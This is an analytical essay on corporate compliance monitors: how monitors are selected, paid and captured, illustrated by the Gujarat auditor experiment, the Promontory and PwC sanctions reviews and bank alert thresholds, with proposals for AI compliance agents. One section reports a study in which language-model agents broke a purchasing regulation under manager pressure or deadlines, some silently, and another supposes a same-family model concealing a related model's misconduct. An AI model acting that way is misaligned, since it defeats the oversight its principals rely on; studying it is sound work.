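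The Department of Justice later extended its policy to monitors under plea agreements and wrote separate principles for civil settlements. In the Criminal Division, the company now proposes candidates and the department chooses among them. This makes favoritism by a prosecutor less likely, but it gives lawyers who want the work a reason to be acceptable to companies. Companies may never propose a lawyer known for expensive, stubborn inquiries. The one-year bar does little to reduce this incentive, because it covers only the company the monitor has just overseen, and most of a lawyer's future clients will be other companies.

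### Whom the monitor works for

It is much harder to say to whom a monitor owes loyalty than it is for a lawyer, who owes it to a client. Veronica Root Martinez put "client" in quotation marks in the title of her 2014 law review article on the subject, *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship*. The company normally hires and pays the monitor directly, as WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008) notes, but the monitor is not an agent of the company or the government. Morford adds that the monitor is not responsible to the shareholders, whose money pays the fee. The public is supposed to benefit from less crime but has no way to complain about a monitor who does a poor job.

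Suppose the device maker's monitor finds a questionable payment in a country the settlement didn't mention. The company would like to handle it quietly, the prosecutors may want to close the case on time, and the public would want someone to investigate. Unless the agreement requires a report, the monitor decides whom to tell. That decision may depend on the monitor's sense of duty, but it may also depend on who is likely to offer the next appointment.

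Ashcroft's position was even more awkward because he was supposed to judge Zimmer impartially while helping prosecutors with their continuing criminal investigation of the industry. Zimmer was therefore paying for part of an investigation that could have produced new charges against it.

This uncertainty probably helps explain why former prosecutors hold so many of these jobs. If nobody can define exactly what a monitor owes the government, prosecutors will feel safer with someone who used to do their work. A company may also want a former prosecutor, because prosecutors are more likely to believe a former colleague who says the company has reformed.

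Gallo and colleagues found no detectable benefit from a monitor's background as a prosecutor, though former prosecutors can be tough. Frederick Lacey, the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb, had been US attorney in the same district as the case, and he recommended firing the chief executive and the general counsel, according to Mondaq (2008). Morford suggested that accountants, engineers or compliance experts might suit some cases better. At the device maker, someone who understood distributors' commissions might be more useful than someone who knew how to run a trial.

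### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how appointment and payment affect a monitor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran there with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996 the state's high court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper the system had good safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

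The plants chose and paid their auditors. An average audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

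1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

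Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors. About 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but the colleges found that only 41 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

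The new system cut the share of readings falsely reported as compliant by about 80 percent, from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Better auditors joining the system don't fully explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). The average fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator could punish them severely, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

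Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much central payment would have achieved alone. They have some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses helped. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Higher pay does little if a plant can also bribe the auditor and nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks are weaker if the plant still chooses its auditor, because plants will still hire auditors known for leniency. An assigned auditor who is paid too little to do the tests may invent the results.

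Another difficulty in applying the experiment to monitorships is that a monitor's judgment that a company's directors take bribery seriously is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. A second team can measure the chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the parts of monitoring that involve checking records, which are also the parts an AI agent could do.

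The company paid both in Zimmer's case and under the old system in Gujarat. Plants in Gujarat could hire a different auditor, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing it honestly. Zimmer had no such choice of monitor, and the price went as high as $52 million. Much therefore seems to depend on who chooses the monitor and who can refuse, as well as on who pays.

### Who would verify AI companies

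Congress is considering a system for AI developers that has much in common with Gujarat's old one. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization. These private bodies, licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether a company's safety plans and practices keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

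The developer would choose its verification organization from those with a license. The bill doesn't say how the two should set the fee or whether the developer could replace a verifier it found too strict. It does bar a company from making pay depend on the result for a different auditor, who would check once a year whether the company was following its published safety plan. Neither that auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other. For the verification organizations, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions.

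Some of the bill's safeguards are stronger than Gujarat's were. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the re-checks in the experiment, although the bill does not require a different organization to do it. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that Congress's audit office would report annually on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so unlike a liability insurer, they would not have to pay for approving a dangerous model.

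Supporters see competition between verifiers as an advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for using the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect a market for verification to draw engineers and security researchers into the field. It may well do so, but verifiers would also compete to give developers what they want, because developers are their customers. Auditors in Gujarat's competitive market had the same incentive to please the firms they audited.

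This danger would be greater under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves without a license and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

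Under California's ASSURE Act, the state would assign evaluators, so firms would not choose their own. A second California bill, SB 813, is closer to the federal approach. The legislature has passed the bill, which would have the state certify verification organizations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

Even a neutral official would struggle to find evaluators with no ties to the industry. METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies, but Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed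 to judge one.

They have a point, but a reasonable person might still question the monitor's impartiality in this case, which is Morford's test. It is probably more practical to disclose such ties, keep the people who have them off the relevant case and have someone else re-check a sample of the work. Excluding everyone with a friend or spouse in the industry could leave hardly anyone who understood the models.

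### Selecting an AI monitor

Choosing an AI compliance agent also involves several decisions that a company could influence separately. A company can read résumés and hold interviews when choosing a human monitor, but with AI it can run ten models on last year's records and keep the one that raises the fewest flags. The device maker could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was avoiding false positives. Prosecutors would have trouble telling whether the model it preferred was more accurate or just missed more bribes. They could find out by testing the models themselves on records in which they had planted fake bribes that the company did not know about.

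An agent's instructions matter as much as the model. An agent told to report any payment more than 5 percent above the contract rate will report many more payments than one given a 50 percent threshold. A human monitor writes the work plan and can change it when something looks odd, but an agent works from a plan that somebody else wrote. Whoever writes that plan does part of the monitor's job and should face the same conflict checks as a monitor.

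Software companies replace their models often, and a new version may give a different result for the same payment. The device maker and the prosecutors could agree to keep the old version until they had seen both versions' results on the same records. That works only if the old version remains available. They can keep their own copy of an open model, but a vendor that runs the model on its own servers may retire it in the middle of a three-year settlement.

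The vendor may also have a conflict of interest. Suppose the device maker pays a software company $20 million a year for AI tools in sales and research, and $200,000 for the agent that monitors its distributors. If the vendor annoyed the device maker, it could lose sales worth a hundred times what it earns from monitoring. Under Morford's rules, a human monitor could not have such a business relationship. The parties to a settlement could require the vendor to disclose its other sales to the company, or choose a vendor that has none.

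Whoever can cancel the contract can end the monitoring. A company that dismissed its human monitor would be breaking its agreement with prosecutors, but it might let a software subscription lapse and blame the budget. The simplest protection is to make the company deposit the fees for the whole term in advance in an account that an outside party controls, and to require the prosecutors' consent before anyone switches the agent off.

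With a firm-run agent, the company makes all of these decisions. If the company and the regulator agree on an agent jointly, they still have to decide who holds the contract. A regulator-run agent removes the company's influence but brings back the risk of another Zimmer case, in which an official picks a favored supplier and makes the company pay. Competitive bidding and a limit on fees would reduce that risk.

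### An AI developer's own model as the monitor

Choosing a vendor is hardest when the company under examination makes AI models itself. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models. The Next Web reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free and that METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

There were presumably practical reasons for this. An investigator with a huge number of logs needs a capable model to read them, and few companies make one. Using the developer's own model also keeps the logs away from competitors. Free credits are not a fee, and METR's staff could question the model's output. But an investigation that depends on the developer's credits may have to stop if the developer stops supplying them.

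The choice of model raises a problem with no close equivalent among human monitors, because the company under investigation may have trained the investigator. A model from the same family as the one being investigated might share whatever flaw caused the misconduct and so fail to recognize it, or it might conceal what the related model had done. The developer could also secretly alter the monitoring model before the investigation.

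A rival's model would be less likely to protect the developer, but the rival would gain from finding fault, and from seeing the logs if the model ran on the rival's servers. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which some people consider unlikely because competition is so fierce, according to Curi. Rivals that reviewed each other might also learn to be lenient and expect leniency in return. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some blind spots.

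An open model in a sealed environment would avoid many of these conflicts, but it might be less capable than the model it was examining. For an important investigation, it seems better to read the logs with the strongest model available and have people re-check a random sample with a second model from another developer. If the two models disagreed about what an agent had done, someone could read that part of the log directly.

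### Which human rules would carry over

Random assignment would be easier with software than with people. A regulator could keep a list of models that had passed its tests and draw one for each company, without worrying about travel or availability. This would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient model. Drawing a new model every few months would also make it harder for the company to practice on one until it learned what that model missed.

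Pooled fees would also work for AI compliance agents. Each company would pay into a fund at a rate the regulator set, and the fund would pay the vendors. Taxpayers would still pay nothing, which was the advantage Ashcroft claimed for the present system, but vendors would no longer depend on the companies they monitored. The fund should also cover credits for running models, so that no investigator has to ask the developer for them. This arrangement would suit a regulator that oversees many companies better than prosecutors, who have only a few monitorships in progress at any time.

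Re-checks probably matter most, and they have to include records the agent cleared. Checking only flagged payments would reveal false positives but never a missed bribe. At the device maker, an outside accountant could examine a random sample of cleared payments each week, though the accountant would still have to recognize any bribe among them. As in Gujarat, pay could depend partly on performance in these checks, which would give the vendor a reason to improve the agent.

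Human monitorships offer no rule for a monitor that works at many companies at once. If a lawyer monitors poorly, the harm is mostly limited to a few companies. If 300 companies use the same model and it misses bribes disguised as training fees, it will miss them at all 300, and a company that discovers the weakness can exploit it until someone else notices. Assigning agents at random would not help if all the vendors had built them on the same model. A regulator would need to keep several models in use, even if one did slightly better than the others in the regulator's tests.

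## How firms weaken monitoring from within

A monitor can start work with no ties to the company and a guaranteed fee, and still come to serve the company's interests. The company's staff supply the records, comment on the drafts and see the monitor far more often than any prosecutor does. A series of small requests may be enough to capture the monitor without a bribe, if each one seems too minor to argue about.

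Some of the best evidence comes from New York, where the state's financial regulator investigated consultants who had examined banks' dealings with countries under US sanctions. Like corporate monitors, these consultants searched a company's records for wrongdoing and wrote reports that the authorities relied on. But the banks had hired them directly, so they had more reason to please their clients than an appointed monitor would.

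### Pressure on drafts

In 2010 the British bank Standard Chartered told regulators that it had evaded US sanctions. The bank's lawyers hired Promontory, a consulting firm that advertised its independence, to find the payments involved. New York's regulator relied partly on Promontory's reports when it settled with the bank in 2012. The settlement covered about 59,000 transactions for Iranian customers, worth some $250 billion.

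*Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2015) compares Promontory's drafts with its final reports. In one draft, the purpose of the review was to find out whether the bank had handled Iranian payments in a way that "might hide information" from its New York branch. In the final version, the purpose was only to find out whether the bank had treated those payments differently from others. Another draft mentioned transactions "that should be called to the attention of authorities". The bank's lawyer thought this sounded alarming, and Promontory changed the wording to "may be of interest to the authorities".

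Some of the requests came with a plausible reason. The bank's lawyers wanted the label "potential violations" removed because, they said, consultants should not make legal judgments. Promontory replaced it with a 15-word description that few readers would have taken for an accusation, although it had told staff in its project plans to look for potential violations.

Promontory's employees testified that they corrected factual mistakes for clients, such as the wrong city for a headquarters, but never changed the substance of a report. When investigators asked about an instruction to make some wording "more bland", a former analyst said it had meant "more accurate". The regulator found such testimony not credible.

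Promontory disputed the findings and accused the regulator of overreach (Zagaris, 2016), but it settled two weeks later. Orrick's *Financial Consulting Firm Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Resolve NYDFS Investigation* (2015) reports that the firm agreed to pay $15 million and to take no new work involving the regulator's confidential information for six months. The firm also acknowledged in the settlement that its reports must reflect its "best independent judgment" (New York State Department of Financial Services, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*).

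Corporate monitors also show their drafts to the company, and a prosecutor who reads only the final report can't tell whether the monitor revised a draft to correct a mistake or to give in to the company. A simple precaution would be to give the prosecutor every draft, along with the company's comments on it.

If both sides agree on an agent and it sends them a yes or no at the same moment, the company has no draft to soften. The problem returns if somebody has to turn the agent's output into a written report, and when the company runs the agent, that person works for the company.

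### Control of information

The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired the accounting firm PwC for a similar review of payments involving sanctioned countries. Compliance Week reports that PwC learned only in the eleventh month of a twelve-month engagement that bank employees had been falsifying wire transfer information. This practice, called wire stripping, removes details that would show a sanctioned country's involvement. A search for "Iran" will miss any payment message from which someone has deleted the word. PwC may therefore have spent most of a year searching records that were less complete than it believed.

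PwC then helped keep this from the regulator. At the bank's request, it removed the English translation of the bank's wire-stripping instructions from its report, according to Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014). PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from consulting for new bank clients in New York, according to Fox Business' *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M, suspended 2 years from new bank consulting*. The settlement criticized PwC's lack of "objectivity, integrity, and autonomy", although Posner (2014) notes that the regulator apparently found no violation of law.

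In November 2014 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU) agreed to pay $315 million over its instructions to PwC and its disclosures to the regulator. That was more than twelve times PwC's penalty and, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014), more than the $250 million the bank had paid for the illegal transactions. A penalty of that size would give a company good reason not to interfere with its monitor's report only if the company expected to be caught.

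Promontory also left out information that would have led to more questions. At Standard Chartered's request, it removed the names of certain branches and the number and value of their dollar payments. The bank worried that American authorities would want to question those branches, most of which didn't know the review existed.

The omission of unfavorable charts was harder to detect. Promontory included a timeline for the bank's Jersey business, where potential violations had fallen. It left out the timelines for Dubai, where potential violations had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. An analyst had predicted "strong pushback" from the bank against showing such "painful information". The Jersey chart was presumably accurate, and a regulator would have had no reason to suspect that less favorable ones were missing.

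An AI compliance agent depends even more than a corporate monitor on the records it receives. It can report a gap only if something in its data or instructions reveals one, and the company controls most of that data.

### Narrowing the scope

Boeing's 2025 settlement kept the consultant away from engineering decisions from the start, and prosecutors at least knew about that limit. A review's scope can also shrink after it starts, without anyone announcing the change.

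Promontory planned a timeline of payments containing words that should have triggered Standard Chartered's sanctions filter, but never finished it. A Promontory managing director admitted that the timeline would have shown when the bank changed the filter. The New York State Department of Financial Services suspected that the timeline would also have revealed a problem with the sample of trade transactions, leading the authorities to ask for a larger sample.

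The scope can also shrink at the end, when the monitor makes its recommendations. In 2013 another consulting firm paid $10 million and accepted a one-year suspension in New York. Orrick (2013) reports that the firm had removed a recommendation aimed at rooting out money laundering from its final report on a bank. Deleting a recommendation doesn't change the findings, but it leaves the bank with less to fix and the regulator with less to check later.

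An AI agent would probably be better at finishing a plan. If the device maker and the prosecutors told it to check every distributor in three countries, it would not skip one because the quarter was ending. But it would not add a fourth country unless its instructions let it, so managers who wanted a narrow inquiry would only have to get the scope limited at the start.

### Familiarity and the hope of later work

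Promontory had worked for Standard Chartered since at least 2007. It earned $54.5 million from the sanctions review and $12.4 million from other work for the bank through 2014. During the review, a senior Promontory analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank. Others looked for arguments that would reduce the count of violations, and one wrote of "big wins" from payments that the firm might be able to drop.

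The Justice Department's one-year employment bar for monitors would not have stopped this, because Promontory already had other business with its client when the review began.

Monitors can also give in to a firm for reasons other than money. The analyst who dealt with the branch names testified that Promontory removed them to avoid wasting time on an argument. A managing director described the employee who had asked for the change as "very aggressive" and wished that Promontory's staff had received better guidance on dealing with the bank. Monitors who work beside the same managers for months learn which subjects cause trouble, and may start to avoid them because they like the managers or are tired of fighting with them.

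It is hard to tell from the outside whether a firm has weakened its monitoring. In 2021 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, penalized CommunityBank of Texas for a compliance program that had been seriously deficient for five years. Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021) points out that outside examiners approved the program during those years. The examiners may have grown too trusting. They may also have checked only that the bank had the right procedures, not whether they worked.

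Replacing monitors regularly is the usual remedy for familiarity. It does little good if the company picks the replacements, as the plants in Gujarat did.

### How banks' software decides what to flag

Banks already use something close to an AI compliance agent. A US bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting them, under the rules set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). No staff could read every payment at a large bank, so software searches them first. The bank runs this software itself, so the software is most like a firm-run agent.

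The software looks for patterns called scenarios. One scenario might describe a customer who splits up cash deposits to keep each one below $10,000, because US banks must report larger ones to the government. A threshold sets how much of the pattern must appear before the software raises an alert. If the threshold is three such deposits in a week, a customer who makes two does not trigger an alert. An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation.

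The bank normally sets the thresholds for alerts, and examiners may object to them later. Suppose the analysts fall behind, and a manager raises a threshold from three deposits to five. The number of alerts drops at once. The manager has not told anyone to ignore a particular customer, and the reports to senior management will show the backlog shrinking.

### Bank of America's Event Processor

Bank of America added another step between the alert and the investigator. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) against Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage, describes a program called Event Processor that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. The bank investigated only groups that scored 20 points or more. Uninvestigated alerts "retired" after 13 months.

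The scores could make the threshold very hard to reach. Compliance Podcast Network's *BOA Part 2*, which reviews FinCEN's findings, reports that large cash deposits at a cash machine counted for a single point. If each such alert added one point, a customer with no other alerts would have needed 20 of them within 13 months to reach the threshold. Yet the bank's tests had linked this risk factor to a reportable case about 57 percent of the time.

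The bank regularly checked samples of groups that fell below the threshold for investigation. In early 2022, about 45 percent of the sampled groups with 19 points deserved a report, compared with about 34 percent in earlier tests of groups with 20 to 24 points, which did go to investigators. Groups just below the threshold therefore seemed more likely to deserve a report than those just above it. The samples came from different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the result should have prompted the bank to lower the threshold.

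According to the SEC, such analyses had shown reportable activity below the threshold since at least April 2020. The bank lowered the threshold in December 2023, after regulators had become involved. It then reviewed some of the old groups and found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering about $4 billion in transactions.

In October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America and credited $750 million of it to a separate penalty from another bank regulator, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The bank admitted to willful violations, but in this area of law "willful" includes reckless disregard and does not require a bad motive. Merrill paid the SEC $7.5 million without admitting the findings.

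### Did the software fail, or did managers limit it?

Event Processor had technical faults. It could not properly distinguish checks from money orders, which made targeted searches harder. Other rules, which had been tested little, reduced some risk scores to zero. One of them suppressed alerts about customers who were exempt from routine reports on large cash transactions, although the bank still had to report suspicious activity by those customers. A good language model might have detected that mistake.

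The software mostly did what people had configured it to do, and the tests exposed the bad threshold, as they should have. According to the Compliance Podcast Network, the bank had built Event Processor partly because it did not have enough investigators to review all its alerts. One recalibration removed more than 8,200 cases from the queue. The report on it called the resulting loss of suspicious activity reports permissible, without explaining why. When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it estimated it would need about 750 more people to handle the cases.

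The Treasury Department believes that the bank put revenue first and kept compliance resources to a minimum. According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, the bank replies that it has invested billions in compliance and is "far along" in fixing the problems. Both could be true, since a bank with $2.7 trillion in assets could spend billions on compliance and still have too few investigators.

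U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts based on how many staff it had to review them, and hid this from its regulator, according to Manatt's *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly*. The bank agreed to pay $613 million, and FinCEN later penalized its chief operational risk officer personally. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Penalizes Individual Banker for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program Failures*, compliance officers allegedly warned this executive in a 2009 memo that the bank was investigating too few alerts, and again in 2010 that staffing was "dangerously thin".

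At CommunityBank of Texas, three analysts each had to review about 100 alerts a day, or one every five minutes. Compliance Services Group reports that the bank's compliance officer then took steps to reduce the number of alerts they reviewed, without enough regard for the risk. The officer may have had no good options, since three analysts could not have properly reviewed 300 alerts a day.

TD Bank's problems also involved software and staffing. In 2024 the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in TD's transaction monitoring, as well as deficiencies in staffing, governance and independent testing. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings.

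Sometimes transactions never reach the monitoring software, so it cannot flag them. A US broker-dealer owned by the Swiss bank UBS promised regulators in 2018 that it would improve its monitoring of foreign-currency payments. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* reports that the firm did not make the changes. More than 50,000 wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored, according to Troutman.

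Regulators publish the cases they decide to punish, so these banks may not be typical. Every bank also needs some threshold, because software that flagged everything would be useless. Still, in most of these cases the bank had evidence that its monitoring was missing too much and didn't act on it because that would have required more staff. A more capable monitor would have given the same managers better evidence of a problem they were already failing to fix.

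AI could relieve the shortage by doing some of the analysts' work. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built with a Danish financial startup. Preset rules applied to about 816,000 sales of digital collectibles raised some three million alerts, because one sale could set off several. AI agents then investigated alerts and drafted case files. In one case, a rule had flagged a buyer only for having a new account. The agent found that the buyer and the seller had been trading items back and forth at nearly constant prices, which suggested they were faking demand.

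A system like this could let a bank investigate groups with 10 points as easily as groups with 20, which would remove the best excuse for a high threshold. But the agents in the prototype still relied on preset rules to raise alerts, and had nothing to investigate when a rule raised none. The startup under scrutiny had also helped to design the system.

### How AI agents respond to their managers

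Event Processor applied its 20-point threshold the same way whatever a manager said. A language model interprets the instructions it receives, so managers might influence its judgment as well as its settings.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An employee asked for toner cartridges, and the model recommended one of five vendors. A state regulation covered the purchase, and the model complied if it chose a vendor with a certificate in environmental management. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The company had told the model to watch costs.

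The researchers varied how the regulation was worded and what they told the model about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. Across these basic tests, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. Ten of the 12 models always complied when the instructions said that the law required certified vendors and mentioned no fine. When the researchers added a small fine that the company would probably escape, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, apparently because it treated the fine as a price.

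In one test, compliance dropped to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine after a manager gave blanket permission to use any vendor. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even more, and five models then complied at most 4 percent of the time, however large the fine. An urgent deadline reduced compliance in every model, and none complied more than 9 percent of the time when the fine was small and there was no other safeguard. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked helped many of the models, but under a deadline only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 recovered completely.

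These agents were asked to buy supplies, not to monitor anyone. Breaking the rule helps a purchasing assistant finish its purchase, whereas a monitor's job is to find broken rules. The tests of managerial pressure also used neutral wording that stated the regulation without telling the model to follow it. Ten of the 12 models were open models that a company can run itself, so the strongest models of late 2026 might resist better.

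Even so, the results are a reason to worry about firm-run agents, which would take instructions from the managers whose departments they check. If the device maker's agent received a message that the board wanted fewer payment delays, it might clear borderline cases it would otherwise have flagged. Nobody has shown that it would, but a regulator could test this by giving an agent the same records, including some known violations, with and without the message.

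The study also found that many of the models that broke the rule corrected themselves when the user asked them to double-check. In 96 percent of roughly 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending the wrong vendor. Someone outside the company who read an agent's reasoning could therefore catch many of its concessions, more than a prosecutor can catch from a consultant's final report. In the remaining 4 percent, the model did not mention the regulation, and some of the most compliant models had the highest share of these silent violations.

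### What changes with an AI monitor

Unlike a human monitor, an AI agent has no career, so the hope of later work does not motivate it. The vendor that sells the agent and the employees who configure it still have that motive.

Familiarity mostly disappears too, although something like it could return through feedback, because many systems learn from the analysts who use them. The prototype by Axelsen and colleagues includes a learning loop that balances missed cases against false alarms. If the device maker's staff kept marking alerts about one profitable distributor as false alarms, an agent like this could learn to stop flagging that distributor. To prevent this, the parties could require an outsider to approve a sample of the corrections before the agent learns from them.

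A company would still control information, scope and thresholds if its monitor were software. It could also still deceive the monitor deliberately, which becomes easier when it has had years to study the monitor. Thresholds probably deserve the most attention, because a single number can determine whether thousands of cases ever reach a person, and changing it looks like routine maintenance.

Software offers a new defense, because a regulator could run a year of old records through the same agent with a lower threshold and see which cases the company's setting had hidden. Repeating a human monitor's work on that scale would cost millions of dollars. Bank of America's tests served a similar purpose, but the results went to an organization that would have had to hire hundreds of people to act on them. The results of any such test should go to the regulator and the company at the same time.

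The new danger is that every copy of an agent can share the same flaw, as happened on a smaller scale with Event Processor. Merrill had its own legal duty to report suspicious activity, but it relied on its parent's Event Processor software, so the 20-point threshold caused both firms to miss reports. Using models from several developers may not be enough to prevent this, since the 12 models that gave way to an urgent deadline came from 11 developers.

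## What monitoring costs

Bank of America and U.S. Bank both limited their alerts when they had too few people to review them. The cost of monitoring therefore affects how much misconduct is caught, because a company that finds monitoring too expensive will look for ways to do less of it.

### How the bill builds up

Suppose the device maker's monitor leads a team of ten lawyers and accountants who each bill 120 hours a month at an average of $600 an hour. The team costs $720,000 a month, or about $26 million over three years. Travel to the foreign sales offices is extra. The monitor's invoice also doesn't include the many hours the company's own staff spend finding documents, preparing for interviews and commenting on drafts.

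If the company persuades the monitor to cut the top rate from $1,200 an hour to $1,000, it saves $24,000 a month. If the monitor decides that the commission records need three more accountants, the bill rises by $216,000 a month. Scope therefore affects the bill much more than the hourly rate does. The monitor helps to define the scope by writing the work plan, and earns money from any extra work it adds, though that work may be justified.

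*Corporate Crime* (Larence 2009), a report to Congress, describes what 13 companies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Seven complained about the scope or amount of their monitor's work, while only three thought the monitor's rate was too high. The highest hourly rate on each monitoring team ranged from $290 to $895. In a related survey, eight companies disclosed total costs ranging from $200,000 to $38.7 million, and half paid less than $5 million.

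One company said that 20 to 30 lawyers were billing it every day and that the monitor's team had attended a community service meeting, though the case was about securities fraud. The monitor declined to give its side to the GAO. A smaller company complained that its monitor filed no reports for two years and then ran up a large bill catching up.

Companies often didn't know where to take such disputes. The Justice Department signs the settlement with the company, and the company signs a separate contract with the monitor. A department official told the GAO that the department therefore could not force a monitor to write a report, even one the settlement required. Of the eight companies with complaints of any kind, three did not know they could go to the department, and three others knew but feared repercussions. One company asked a US attorney for help with a fee it considered too high. The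 prosecutor told the company to settle the matter quickly with the monitor, and the company signed the contract anyway.

Two companies said they had little leverage because the monitor could report them for breaking their settlement, according to earlier GAO testimony. Some of this weakness is useful, since a company that could easily dismiss or underpay its monitor would have the same power that the polluting plants in Gujarat had over their auditors. But the companies had no neutral person to ask whether 30 lawyers were too many. Larence recommended that every settlement explain the department's role in such disputes. The sample was small, and nine of the 13 companies surveyed thought the monitor's total pay was reasonable.

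### Apple and Michael Bromwich

Apple's dispute with its monitor lasted almost two years, even though Apple could complain to a judge. In July 2013, after a trial, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped publishers fix e-book prices. Most companies accept a monitor as part of a settlement, but Apple had fought the case and was appealing.

The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple first asked for a ten-year monitorship. Cote allowed two years and limited the monitor to reviewing Apple's antitrust policies and training, because she thought a general check on Apple's compliance could be very expensive and intrusive. In October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had been involved in four earlier monitorships.

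Bromwich wanted $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee, for a total of $1,265. He also wanted $1,025 an hour for a colleague who knew antitrust law, which was not his specialty. *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (Cote, 2014) recounts that Apple offered $800 and $700. Bromwich's side refused to bargain, arguing that a monitor should not negotiate pay with the company being monitored. The court order let the Justice Department approve the fee and made Apple pay it, an arrangement much like Zimmer's. In his first two weeks Bromwich billed $138,432.40, equal to about 109 hours at his full rate.

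Apple also objected to Bromwich's interviews. Within a week of his appointment, he asked to meet directors and senior executives. The court had told him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple argued most interviews should wait until then. Its representative added that there was "a lot of anger" about the case inside the company. Bromwich thought Apple's outside lawyers were shielding its managers, so he wrote directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and later to the board.

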